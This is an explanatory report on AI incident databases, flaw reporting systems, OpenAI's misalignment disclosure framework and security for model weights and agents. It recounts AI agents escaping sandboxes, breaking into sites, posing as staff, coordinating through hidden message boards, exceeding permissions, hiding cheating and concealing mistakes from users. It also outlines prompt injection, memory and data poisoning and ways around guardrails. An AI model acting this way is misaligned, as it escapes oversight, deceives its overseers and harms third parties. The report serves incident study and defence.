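The AI Incident Database (AIID) is the best-known manually maintained collection of AI incident reports. Anyone can submit a published report, even anonymously. Editors decide whether it describes an AI incident and group all reports of the same event under one entry. The AI Incident Database compares its approach to aviation's, which became safe by learning from every failure, but its examples show that AI failures are much more varied than aviation failures. They include a camera system that misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate and a companion chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager towards suicide.

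Each entry then needs a label so that users can find similar events. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a separate project that uses language models to sort AIID's reports under five classification schemes. Because nobody reviews these labels by hand, the Initiative ran a pilot comparing eight models with two expert reviewers.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, automates far more. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news stories, and software writes each summary and the reasons for labelling the event an incident or a hazard. An incident has caused harm, while a hazard could plausibly lead to it. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) is classed as an incident because users lost files and whole databases. The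 case resembles the earlier example of the deleted customer records, except that the press reported these users' losses.

The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) is a much odder entry, because it records a reorganisation rather than something an AI system did. The software-generated rationale is that closing a safety team plausibly makes future harm more likely, which may be true. The monitor carries a disclaimer that its contents should not be treated as the official views of the OECD or its members.

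The OECD has also developed a common reporting framework so that different countries can describe incidents in the same terms. It has 29 fields, seven of which are compulsory. However, a common framework cannot supply missing information, and newspaper articles rarely give the model's version or the agent's permissions.

MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, collects details of AI incidents directly from companies. Its incident-sharing site takes confidential reports of model tampering, planted data, voice cloning and other malicious acts, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. The public therefore cannot check or count the original reports.

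### Why the counts do not measure frequency

In 2025, the Anti-Corruption Report put AIID's total at 1,140 incidents. The OECD's monitor was adding about 330 a month, so it added more in four months than AIID had in its whole history. The two databases differed in how they found stories and in what they counted as an incident.

A more recent analysis, from June 2026, covered about 1,400 incidents. PPC Land's *Most AI harm comes from software, not robots* reports that ChatGPT appeared in 4.3% of them, more than any other language model. This does not show that ChatGPT is the most dangerous model, because it has a very large number of users and journalists are more likely to find a publisher for a story about a chatbot's mistake if readers know the chatbot. To compare risks, a researcher would also need to know how often people used each model and for what.

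Press coverage also changes over time. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, reporters looked for similar events and companies searched their old logs. A rise in entries that autumn could reflect more incidents, more searching or both. Entries also vary in how much they cover. The OECD's entry on GPT-5.6 combines losses by users around the world, whereas another incident tracker might have recorded each deleted database separately.

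Most near misses never appear in public incident records. The records can still show that a kind of failure has happened and roughly how it unfolded, but a doubling in the number of entries is poor evidence that AI has become twice as dangerous.

### Flaws and incidents

An incident is something that happened, while a flaw is something that could be made to happen, perhaps repeatedly. Suppose a researcher shows on a test machine that an agent treats any folder with "2019" in its name as old and deletes it. The agent has a flaw, but no customer has lost anything. If the same agent then deletes a hospital's live records, there is also an incident.

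*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The definition includes flaws that have already caused harm. The paper uses "hazard" and "vulnerability" for conditions that may lead to an incident. The two terms differ mostly by profession, with safety engineers preferring "hazard" and security specialists preferring "vulnerability".

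Flaw reports have an advantage over incident records because a developer can reproduce the fault, fix it and test the repair before anyone is harmed. But a flaw found in a laboratory may never matter in practice, while an incident proves that the failure can happen in real use.

Security researchers have reported software flaws to the companies responsible for decades, usually giving them time to fix a flaw before publishing it. AI has no equally settled practice. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, March 2025) called for standard flaw reports and protection for the outside researchers who write them. *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (Myers) describes a proposed Disclosure Coordination Center and the team's plan for a prototype website where researchers could submit such reports. In June 2026, a related group presented a working system called FLARE-AI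 ("Flaw Reporting for AI").

### The audit of twelve reporting systems

Before building FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues examined twelve systems run by developers, security organisations and public databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The table gives their figures, with FLARE-AI in the last row. A range means the number of fields depends on the reporter's answers or choices.

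| System | What it accepts | Required fields | All fields | Kinds of information covered | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | 10 | Yes |
| Google (AI bug programme) | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 | No |
| OpenAI (content form) | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | 8 | No |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | 11 | No |
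| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | 13 | Yes |
| CISA | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | All incidents | 15 | 53 | 19 | No |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities, hazards | 6 | 13–19 | 11 | No |
| Mozilla (0DIN) | All types, but only incidents already reported elsewhere | 9 | 10 | 9 | No |
| AIID | All types | 7 | 19 | 9 | Yes |
| AIAAIC | All types | 9 | 10 | 9 | No |
| OECD | All types | 7 | 29 | 21 | No |
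| FLARE-AI | All types | 6 | 17–30 | 22 | Yes |

CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, coordinates the repair of flaws that affect several suppliers. AVID and AIAAIC are independent public collections of incident and flaw reports. The 0DIN programme pays researchers who report flaws.

Longer reporting forms do not always cover more kinds of information. MITRE's form has 53 fields and covers 19 kinds, while the OECD's has 29 fields and covers 21. The number of required fields also matters, because a volunteer may give up on a form with 18 of them.

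After a report is submitted, nine of the twelve systems allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organisations. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share flaw reports with competitors, even when the same technique might work on a competitor's model. The Frontier Model Forum's members have their confidential agreement, but an outside researcher cannot count on a report to one company reaching the others.

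Many of the researchers consulted did not know which reporting channels existed, and some developers have two or three addresses for different kinds of problem. Google divides prompt-based attacks into four categories but accepts only three in its bug programme. The forms also often omit facts that developers need. A fault in Claude, for example, may appear only in one version, or only when people use the model through another company's product, yet most forms collect little more than the model's name. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to, although the answer determines how quickly a developer has to act.

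Some evidence is illegal to possess. A researcher who finds that an image generator produces child sexual abuse material could commit a crime by saving the output as proof. Of the twelve systems, only AIID had guidance on this.

### How one FLARE-AI report reaches several recipients

Suppose a researcher discovers that a hidden sentence on a web page makes agents from three companies delete files. If every organisation had its own form, the researcher would have to describe the flaw separately to each company, CERT/CC and a public database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* estimates that informing a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

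FLARE-AI first asks the reporter whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Our researcher would answer no, yes and no. The software would then show the questions about malicious use and skip those about past harm. If the third answer were yes, the software would direct the reporter to the proper authorities and would not accept the material.

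Next, the researcher selects the affected products and describes the flaw. The software displays the developers' relevant policies so that the researcher can identify which one the behaviour may violate. There are up to 30 fields, of which only six are compulsory. The optional fields let the researcher add details that would help a developer reproduce the flaw.

The result is a file in JSON-LD, a format that lets different programs recognise what each piece of information means. The researcher can download the file without sending it to anyone, in which case FLARE-AI keeps no copy. Alternatively, the software can suggest recipients based on the affected models. The researcher chooses from dozens of developers, security agencies and databases, and the software sends them the report through automatic connections or official email addresses. All three companies could then start work on the same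 day, even if none of them would have told its competitors.

Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* traces the idea to a 2024 workshop and describes FLARE-AI and CERT/CC as possible parts of a reporting chain that federal agencies want to build. Longpre and colleagues, however, call FLARE-AI a coordination tool. It does not produce the forms regulators require, so using it would not by itself meet a company's legal duties.

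Sending a report to everyone is easier than getting the flaw fixed. A developer may ignore the report or need facts that the researcher does not have, and a small company may lack the staff to process reports in the new format. Sending an unfixed flaw to many organisations also gives it more chances to leak. Most importantly, FLARE-AI's effect on the number of reports or the speed of repairs is still unknown. In the early trials, security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had already found. This revealed confusing terms and missing answers, which is good evidence about the form but little evidence of what recipients will do. The consultations were mostly with North American and European organisations.

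### Incidents in companies' financial filings

Public records let outsiders check what companies tell their investors. American listed companies file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) explains that the 10-K must include material risks, roughly those a reasonable investor would consider important.

A company can therefore leave many incidents out of its 10-K without breaking this rule. A chatbot's false answer can badly harm one person without mattering to a trillion-dollar company's finances. Filings for investors are therefore a poor place to look for particular incidents.

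*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares incidents and filings by type of risk, so a company's filing can match an incident without mentioning it. If a bank's chatbot leaks customer data, a general warning about AI and privacy in the bank's 10-K counts as a match. The study started with 9,001 incidents, of which 2,230 involved at least one company registered with the SEC. It also required filings from before and after each incident, and the final number, according to its title, was 1,901.

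The study coded incidents and passages from filings with the same set of labels, and then sorted the incidents into four groups:

- covered, if the company disclosed the type of risk both before and after the incident
- eventually disclosed, if it did so only afterwards
- dropped, if it did so only beforehand
- missed, if it never did.

When the study grouped risks into seven broad domains, 42% of the incidents were still missed. When it counted a mention of any type of AI harm, 26% were missed. Both figures favor the companies, because when an incident involved several of them, a disclosure by one was enough.

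A company could score well under this method by listing every imaginable risk, whether or not it faces them. To check for this, *Whose Risks Count?* shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents within a year. If the real incidents matched the filings no better than the shuffled ones, readers could learn little from the filings about the company's actual exposure. A long list of generic warnings would also score better than one honest paragraph about a real failure, though investors may learn more from the paragraph. The comparison excludes private AI developers that do not file with the SEC.

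### OpenAI's voluntary deadlines

In early September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had known about its agents' takeover of DseWiki, the German wiki, but decided not to disclose it. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI replied that the takeover was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It then promised a framework for disclosing such cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points to a gap in the EU code of practice that OpenAI signed. The code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of agents' messages is not clearly either.

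The framework followed on 16 September in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that is inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee can flag a case. The safety and alignment teams investigate, and senior staff decide whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the target times:

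| Type of case | Time to publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure, with little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Large investigation, for example where the case may require notice to a third party | No fixed time |

OpenAI told reporters that the Hugging Face break-in would have gone into the last group, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The wiki probably would have too, since it belonged to someone else. So the deadlines are shortest for cases that affect nobody outside OpenAI, and the framework does not guarantee that the kind of event that prompted it will be published faster. A deadline for a short first notice would help here too.

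OpenAI published six cases with the framework. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes one from October 2025, when OpenAI was testing whether a model could cite public data. The model could not find what it needed, so it uploaded a file to a temporary hosting service and tried to cite it. In April 2026, agents that were supposed to complete a workbook using only local files had trouble sharing them. One agent put the files on the public internet and sent the others a link.

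NDTV describes another case in which an unreleased model in training wrote instructions telling the agent to ignore OpenAI's orders and hide the times it had cheated. The remaining reports include models that concealed mistakes from users. Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* that all the incidents came to light while the systems were still in development. Most reporting laws would not have required OpenAI to disclose events like these, so the public might not have learned about them without the framework.

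The two cases with known dates took about eleven and five months to reach the public, so it will be a real improvement if OpenAI keeps to 12 business days for similar cases. Outsiders will be able to check whether it does if each report states when somebody flagged the case, but they won't be able to check which cases OpenAI withheld. According to NDTV, OpenAI cautions that the six cases are neither a full account nor a measure of how often models misbehave. OpenAI also wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators, which would leave less to its managers' judgement.

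### Two accounts of the same tests

In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, a research company, tested whether AI agents would break rules when given an impossible task. It told the agents never to give up on finding the official answers to problems that were supposedly in the FrontierMath benchmark but did not exist. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind FrontierMath, had not agreed to take part. Both organisations later published accounts, so this is one of the few incidents for which outsiders can read both sides.

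On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website for administrator passwords and evaluation logs. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that Epoch noticed the traffic and set up a decoy access point and a hotline for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours, Epoch received 36,411 requests at the decoy and 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch employees. Trajectory discovered the activity when it read the agents' transcripts, and told Epoch the next morning.

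The two organisations moved the tests to a local copy of the site. On 23 October, some agents recognised the copy, found the real site's IP address and connected to it directly. When Trajectory blocked the addresses, an agent found another. A proxy meant to stop direct connections also failed, because an agent fetched public pages through an outside web-reading service. The agents also exchanged methods of attack by posting messages in a shared store of software packages.

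From 26 October, Epoch knowingly took part in more tests with internet access, and the agents sent over 65,000 further requests to the decoy. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Trajectory suspended all its tests on 2 November. Trajectory admitted failings in its procedures, including running experiments without consent. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents accessed no private data.

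Each organisation had evidence that the other lacked. Epoch could count what arrived at its server, and Trajectory could read what the agents had been trying to do. Either account would have been easier to doubt on its own, particularly Trajectory's, because Trajectory had caused the problem. Trajectory also said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but TecnoAndroid notes that Epoch did not independently verify this.

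### From selected cases to rates

OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents by October, according to an Axios report relayed in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*. The number is less alarming than it sounds, because many of the incidents came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and a company can run hundreds of thousands of tests. Still, the six published cases are a small sample by comparison.

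Anthropic's published test results are more useful for measuring frequency. In one set of tests, Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs, and the same tests could be run on a later model. The rate does not apply to ordinary use, however, because the model could not complete the test tasks without escaping. The same caution applies to Trajectory's agents, which had an impossible goal and orders not to stop.

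Selected cases are much better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens. One well-documented escape proves that a particular barrier can fail, and other companies can test their own barriers in the same way. Cases from different authors can also support one another. OpenAI's agents used message boards on the German wiki and in the Hugging Face attack, and Trajectory found agents building a message board out of a package store. If Trajectory identified its model correctly, the behaviour is not limited to one developer's models, which reports from OpenAI alone could not have shown.

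An absence of published incidents is harder to interpret, because the company may have safe models, poor monitoring or lawyers who advise against disclosure. Independent searches provide a partial check. After the report on the German wiki, volunteers kept finding more sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). If outsiders find incidents that a company has not disclosed, its published record is incomplete. But volunteers can only find traces on public sites, so they would miss an agent that misbehaved inside a customer's network.

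Companies could make their records more informative without revealing sensitive details. OpenAI, for instance, could report each quarter how many cases its employees flagged, how many it published, how many it was still investigating and how many it decided to keep private, with a broad reason for each group. An outside auditor could read a random sample of the unpublished cases and judge whether they were less serious than the published ones.

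## Model security

Model security must address several different attacks. An intruder may steal a model's weights or plant harmful examples in a developer's training data. Once a model is in service, users can abuse it or collect its answers to build a copy. An agent may also follow instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, using permissions that its owner gave it. A defence against one of these attacks often does little against the others. Restricting access to the weights, for example, does not stop an agent from following malicious instructions in an email.

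### Why thieves want the weights

Several later proposals build on a study of weight theft by the American research organisation RAND (2024). Stolen weights are attractive largely because training a model is so expensive. The computing reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief pays only to run the model, which RAND estimated at the time to cost less than half a cent for about 750 words, and can run it without the developer's filters or monitoring. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had already leaked irreversibly.

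Model weights are easier to guard than a developer's other secrets. They can fill terabytes, and most employees need to use the model but not to copy the file. By contrast, an engineer can remember a model's design, and training data often comes from public websites.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to obtain a model's weights, from attacking unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. One tool, a $180 USB cable, gives an attacker full remote control of a device. The experts estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, and RAND defined a security level (SL) for each class. Each level includes the security measures of the levels below it.

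| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication; access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights only on servers; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy; two independent layers of security |
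| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights; eight layers |

A company at SL2 could follow good practice throughout and still lose its weights to a disgruntled employee, because protection from insiders starts at SL3.

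The limit on outgoing data at SL4 relies on the size of the weights. Suppose they take up two terabytes, and the only connection out of the secure network carries 100 kilobytes per second. That is enough for more than 15,000 words of text every second, but copying the weights would take about 231 days, even if the thief had the whole connection and nobody noticed. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure very useful and easy to work under, while others thought it ineffective and severely harmful to legitimate work.

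The experts also disagreed about the higher levels. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. SL4 and SL5 therefore reflect expert judgement rather than test results. In 2024, RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

### What developers have promised

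Many developers have since written weight security into their safety policies, which set out the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve such policies and lists weight security among the elements they share. Google DeepMind's policy uses RAND's levels, from SL2 to SL4. But according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), the policy does not specify the measures for each level, because the company expects them to change substantially. That is a fair reason not to publish a fixed list, but without published measures, outsiders cannot check whether the company has reached the level it names.

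The researchers who developed RAND's levels criticised the promises themselves in an essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. DeepMind planned only SL2 for a model that would substantially help someone cause mass casualties, which would leave the model exposed to criminal syndicates and insiders. OpenAI, they wrote, had committed to no concrete security measures even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Developers revise these policies often, so the details may have changed. The essay's explanation for the weak promises is that a company bears only part of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model, and loses ground to competitors if it alone spends heavily on security.

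OpenAI's policy covers the development period, which others tend to neglect. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that the company requires additional security at this stage for models that have reached, or that it expects to reach, its "Critical" level of capability. This is sensible because a model can be stolen before its release.

The actual security of the weights is harder to establish. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker offered a personal estimate because the information was not public, and mentioned that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops. RAND's SL2 already rules that out. Until someone checks compliance, a security level in a safety policy states only what the company intends. Another RAND report describes several ways to check, including government enforcement and an industry consortium that certifies companies.

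### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, has made the most detailed attempt to turn the top level into requirements. Its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published as a preliminary draft in March 2026, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It is mainly meant for a developer close to automating its own AI research, whose models a rival state would badly want to steal or sabotage. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding that they need it.

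The draft would put the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated areas inside a network with no outside connection. Each enclave would occupy a single building and run only code that the developer had tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data would make theft impractical even if every other defence failed. Because of this limit, employees would have to carry larger transfers out on encrypted drives. The limit could also rule out training one model across several data centres, which requires machines to exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training might work with one exchange a day by drive.

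Hardware is another obstacle. In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing, in which data stays encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. Two years later, the draft still finds gaps in commercial AI chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the host computer's processor for some of this protection, and chip makers generally don't promise protection against physical attacks. New hardware takes years to develop, so developers would have to request these features well before they needed them.

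Security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the work, but this does not commit their companies to the draft. The draft also lacks measures specifically for a model that tries to copy itself elsewhere or sabotage research, although many defences against spies would help. That omission has looked more serious since the summer of 2026, when agents repeatedly escaped their test environments.

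Even a perfect enclave would not protect the knowledge of how to build a better model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts RAND's five levels to this problem and identifies 44 possible methods of attack. A useful research idea may fit into a few lines of code or a short conversation, so limits on data transfer do little to protect it. The paper mainly recommends dividing the knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At the highest levels, this could mean isolated offices and restrictions on travel and remote work, which would be a heavy burden for researchers who are used to discussing their ideas freely.

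### Poisoned data and copied answers

A developer that collects training text from the web cannot know who wrote all of it. An attacker could publish material that teaches a model a hidden behaviour that might not appear until much later. The SL5 draft would have developers keep all outside data in a separate area until software had screened it and people had reviewed it. But Thiergart and colleagues accept that the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

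Human review cannot make up for weak detection. RAND mentions a rumour that GPT-4's training data exceeded ten terabytes. If all of that were text, one person reading nonstop at 250 words a minute would need more than 12,000 years to finish it. Reviewers can therefore examine only a small selection, and may never notice an attacker who can fool the screening software.

Attackers can also get around the protection of a model's weights by copying the model through its answers. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the output of another. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, and the Linux Foundation asks policymakers not to confuse the technique with misappropriation. It becomes a security problem when a customer secretly uses it to copy a competitor's model. Limiting outgoing data does little to prevent this, because the service is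 supposed to send out answers. RAND's SL3 instead calls for limiting the number of requests from one account and monitoring for malicious queries. These measures make copying harder, but someone with many accounts could still look like many ordinary customers.

Some users want a model to do something its developer has forbidden, so developers train it to refuse and put filters around it. Britain's AI Security Institute says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that these safeguards are improving but still have vulnerabilities. Under their agreement, members of the Frontier Model Forum can also warn each other about new jailbreaks.

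### Hostile instructions and excessive permissions

Agents are harder to secure than chatbots because they act on what they read. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes two main routes of attack besides hidden instructions (prompt injection). In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false information that the agent keeps and acts on in later tasks, perhaps long after the original source has gone. An attacker can also compromise a tool that the agent uses. The compromised tool can both run harmful code and send hostile text straight to the model.

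The Forum divides the defences into two kinds. Probabilistic controls make an attack less likely to succeed. For instance, developers train models to rank the operator's instructions above text from strangers, and use classifiers to look for known attacks. Deterministic controls enforce a fixed rule regardless of the model's output. If the network blocks every address except two, the agent cannot send data to a third, even if hidden text instructs it to.

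CaMeL, a design the Forum cites, applies this idea to the agent's data. It turns the user's request into a small program, and a separate interpreter runs the program while tracking where each piece of data came from. If a user asks an agent to send meeting notes to a colleague, the interpreter can refuse an address that came from the notes. This guarantee depends on the policy the interpreter enforces. A rule that lets the agent write to anyone would allow an address that an attacker planted in the notes.

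A simpler approach is to avoid what practitioners call the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent can read private data, encounters untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. An agent that combines all three is much more likely to leak the data. An email assistant usually does, so a message from a stranger could make it collect confidential emails and forward them. Its owner could break the combination by letting it send messages only to approved recipients. This would make the assistant less useful, but perhaps not by much for someone who mostly writes to the same few colleagues.

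The rule covers only data theft. An agent that reads a hostile file and has permission to delete records can do serious damage without sending anything out. For irreversible actions like this, the Forum recommends asking a person to confirm. But people who see many such requests may approve them without reading, which gives only an illusion of oversight. It seems better to ask only about a few actions, such as deletions and payments, and use fixed limits for the rest.

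### The Alliance's seven layers

The Open Secure AI Alliance divides an agent system into seven layers, and the table lists tools from its members for each one. Most of these tools appear in Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, which groups them under different headings.

| Layer | What it does | Tools from members |
|---|---|---|
| Model and inference | Reasons and produces output | Safetensors for weight files; Garak, which scans models for leaks and jailbreaks |
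| Agent and context | Plans, remembers, selects tools and delegates | Nvidia's agent skills, sets of instructions that the company scans and signs |
| Guest harness | Organises the work and requests actions | NOOA; Amazon's Strands Agents |
| Policy, identity and governance | Checks identities, rules, budgets and approvals | SPIFFE and SPIRE; asago, which turns written policies into limits on agents |
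| Enforcement | Allows, narrows or blocks an action | Nvidia's OpenShell; Amazon's Cedar |
| Containment and recovery | Isolates or stops the agent and restores what it changed | Veeam's Kanister, which backs up and recovers data |
| Trusted foundation | Provides hardware identity, isolation and protected keys | None among the tools in Nvidia's two announcements |

The most useful idea here is separating the harness from enforcement. The harness can only request an action, and the system the action would affect decides whether to allow it. An attacker who takes over the agent therefore cannot approve its requests if the enforcement software runs where the agent cannot change it.

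Safetensors is a file format for model weights that addresses a narrow but serious danger. Some older formats can also contain instructions that a computer carries out when it opens the file, so simply loading a stranger's model could compromise the machine. A Safetensors file is safe to open because it contains only the weights and a description of how they fit together. The model may still be unsafe to use, since the format does not remove hidden behaviour that someone has trained into the weights. Model signing serves a separate purpose and can show whether the file has changed since someone signed it.

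SPIFFE is a standard for giving software services identities, and SPIRE is software that issues them. Without such a system, services often prove who they are with a long-lived password that anyone who finds it can use. SPIRE checks certain facts about a running program, such as the machine it is on, and then issues a short-lived cryptographic identity. A payroll database could use this to accept requests from the company's payroll agent and reject those from its marketing agent. But a payroll agent misled by a hostile document still has a valid identity, so checking identity alone would not stop its requests. Deciding which requests to allow requires a further rule, such as letting the payroll agent read one employee's record at a time but never export them all.

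Nvidia offers little evidence of how well the members' tools work. Uber's monitoring system follows more than 200,000 agent sessions a day, so it can operate on a large scale, but that figure doesn't measure how many attacks it catches or misses. A common set of tests would help companies choose between these tools more than another list of contributions would.

### What NOOA prevents and leaves open

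NOOA, Nvidia's framework for building agents, is a good example to examine in detail because its documentation states its limits clearly. A developer writes the agent as a single object in the Python programming language. Some of the object's functions contain ordinary code, which does the same thing every time. Others contain only a description, and the model works out what to do when the program runs, usually by writing and running more Python.

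With NOOA, a company could rebuild the agent that deleted a customer's live records so that an ordinary function checks a folder's date and blocks deletion if the folder is recent. Engineers could test this function before any model used it, which is much harder to do with an instruction such as "delete only old files". NOOA also records each call to the model and each piece of code the agent runs, so an investigator could see where the agent went wrong.

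But the model can bypass the safe function by writing its own code to delete a folder. NOOA inspects the code before running it and blocks certain software modules. In a warning published with NOOA, Nvidia describes these checks as "defense-in-depth guardrails, not a containment boundary". They catch common mistakes and code that would freeze the program, but they cannot reliably stop code written to get around them, because Python offers too many other ways to reach files and load software. Nvidia therefore tells developers to always run such agents inside a sandbox enforced by the operating system.

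Nvidia's sandbox, OpenShell, can limit what an agent reads, writes, runs and reaches over the network, although Nvidia described it as an early preview. Its protection depends on someone correctly deciding what the agent may access. If a company gave the agent access only to an archive folder, even badly mistaken code could not delete the live records. If it also connected the live folder because the agent occasionally needed a file from there, the sandbox would allow the code to delete those records.

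According to the documentation for version 0.0.12, NOOA silently stops tracing if the developer has not started a separate viewing program. This is convenient for someone experimenting on a laptop, but a company should test its logging before it gives the agent any real work. Otherwise, it might discover only after an incident that the evidence it needs was never recorded.

Nvidia deserves credit for the warning, which fits the software's status as a research project. It also shows why no one should treat NOOA as a security barrier, even though the Alliance describes it as a tool that makes agents easier to test, trace, audit and govern.

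### CoSAI and the Model Context Protocol

CoSAI addresses the same problems with written guidance, and in July 2025 it published principles for designing secure agents. CoSAI's *Security Guidance & Thought Leadership* summarises these principles as setting trust boundaries, minimising privileges and making actions auditable. In the deleted records case, they would mean treating a customer's files as untrusted, giving the agent no access to live folders, and recording each deletion.

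In January 2026, CoSAI followed with a guide to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools and data. Before MCP, a developer who wanted an agent to use a calendar, a database and a payment service often had to write a separate connection for each. With MCP, each service describes its functions in a standard form, and any compatible agent can call them. This saves work, but also makes it easy to give an agent many powers that nobody has considered together. For example, an agent with access to both a calendar and a payment service might follow malicious instructions in an invitation and make a payment.

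The CoSAI guide covers threat models, access controls and safe ways to set up MCP. MCP lets users restrict an agent to particular tools or give it one-time access to sensitive information, but the Frontier Model Forum explains that such guidance is necessary because the protection depends on how carefully companies implement these controls. For example, one product that supports MCP could ask for approval before each payment, while another accepts every request. Some developers also keep directories of tools they have vetted, and companies can try any other tool in a sandbox before giving it real data.

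CoSAI published further research on agent identity in April 2026. In May, it announced that a second version of its MCP guidance was coming (CoSAI, 2026). A new version so soon is reasonable for a technology changing this quickly, but it means that a company claiming to follow CoSAI's guidance should say which version it follows. Preferably, the company should also demonstrate what happens when a tool sends its agent a hostile instruction.

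### Using AI to secure other software

Much of what the industry calls AI security uses AI to protect ordinary software. Akrites handles reports of flaws in open-source projects, and several Alliance members contribute tools that search for such flaws, including Microsoft's MDASH, Capital One's VulnHunter and a system from Visa. This work can also protect AI systems, since harnesses and model servers are software and have bugs too. But even if a company patches every flaw these coalitions find, its agent can still follow a hostile instruction, such as one to send the company's payroll to a stranger.

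### The dispute over open weights

The Alliance's best evidence that defenders need open models is the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Nvidia, Hugging Face used an open model to analyse more than 17,000 actions after closed tools had refused. Running the model on its own machines also let it avoid sending sensitive evidence to another company. The Linux Foundation adds that a wide community can test open models and find their weaknesses, whereas a closed system can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

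The argument against releasing model weights is that nobody can reverse it. The Linux Foundation itself concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions can be hard to trace. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a public model, so its five security levels become irrelevant. If the developer of a closed model discovers a dangerous jailbreak, it can change the model on its servers and protect every user at once. The developer of an open model can publish a better version, but anyone who wants the dangerous answers can keep using the old one.

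The Alliance's comparison with open-source software is weakest here. A hospital has a strong reason to patch a flaw in its database software because it is the potential victim, but someone who uses an open model to plan an attack has no reason to install a safer version. Openness also reveals less about a model than about ordinary software. A programmer may spot a backdoor by reading source code, but nobody can read billions of weights in the same way. Researchers with the weights can run tests and study the model's internal workings, which helps, but they may still miss a hidden behaviour.

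The Hugging Face case shows that a company should have a capable model ready before an incident, one that no supplier can switch off. The Alliance draws a broader conclusion, but an existing open model was good enough for the job, so the case does not show that developers should publish every new frontier model. Closed developers could meet part of the need by giving verified incident responders less restricted access. But companies would still depend on the supplier's approval, and some could not legally send the supplier their evidence.

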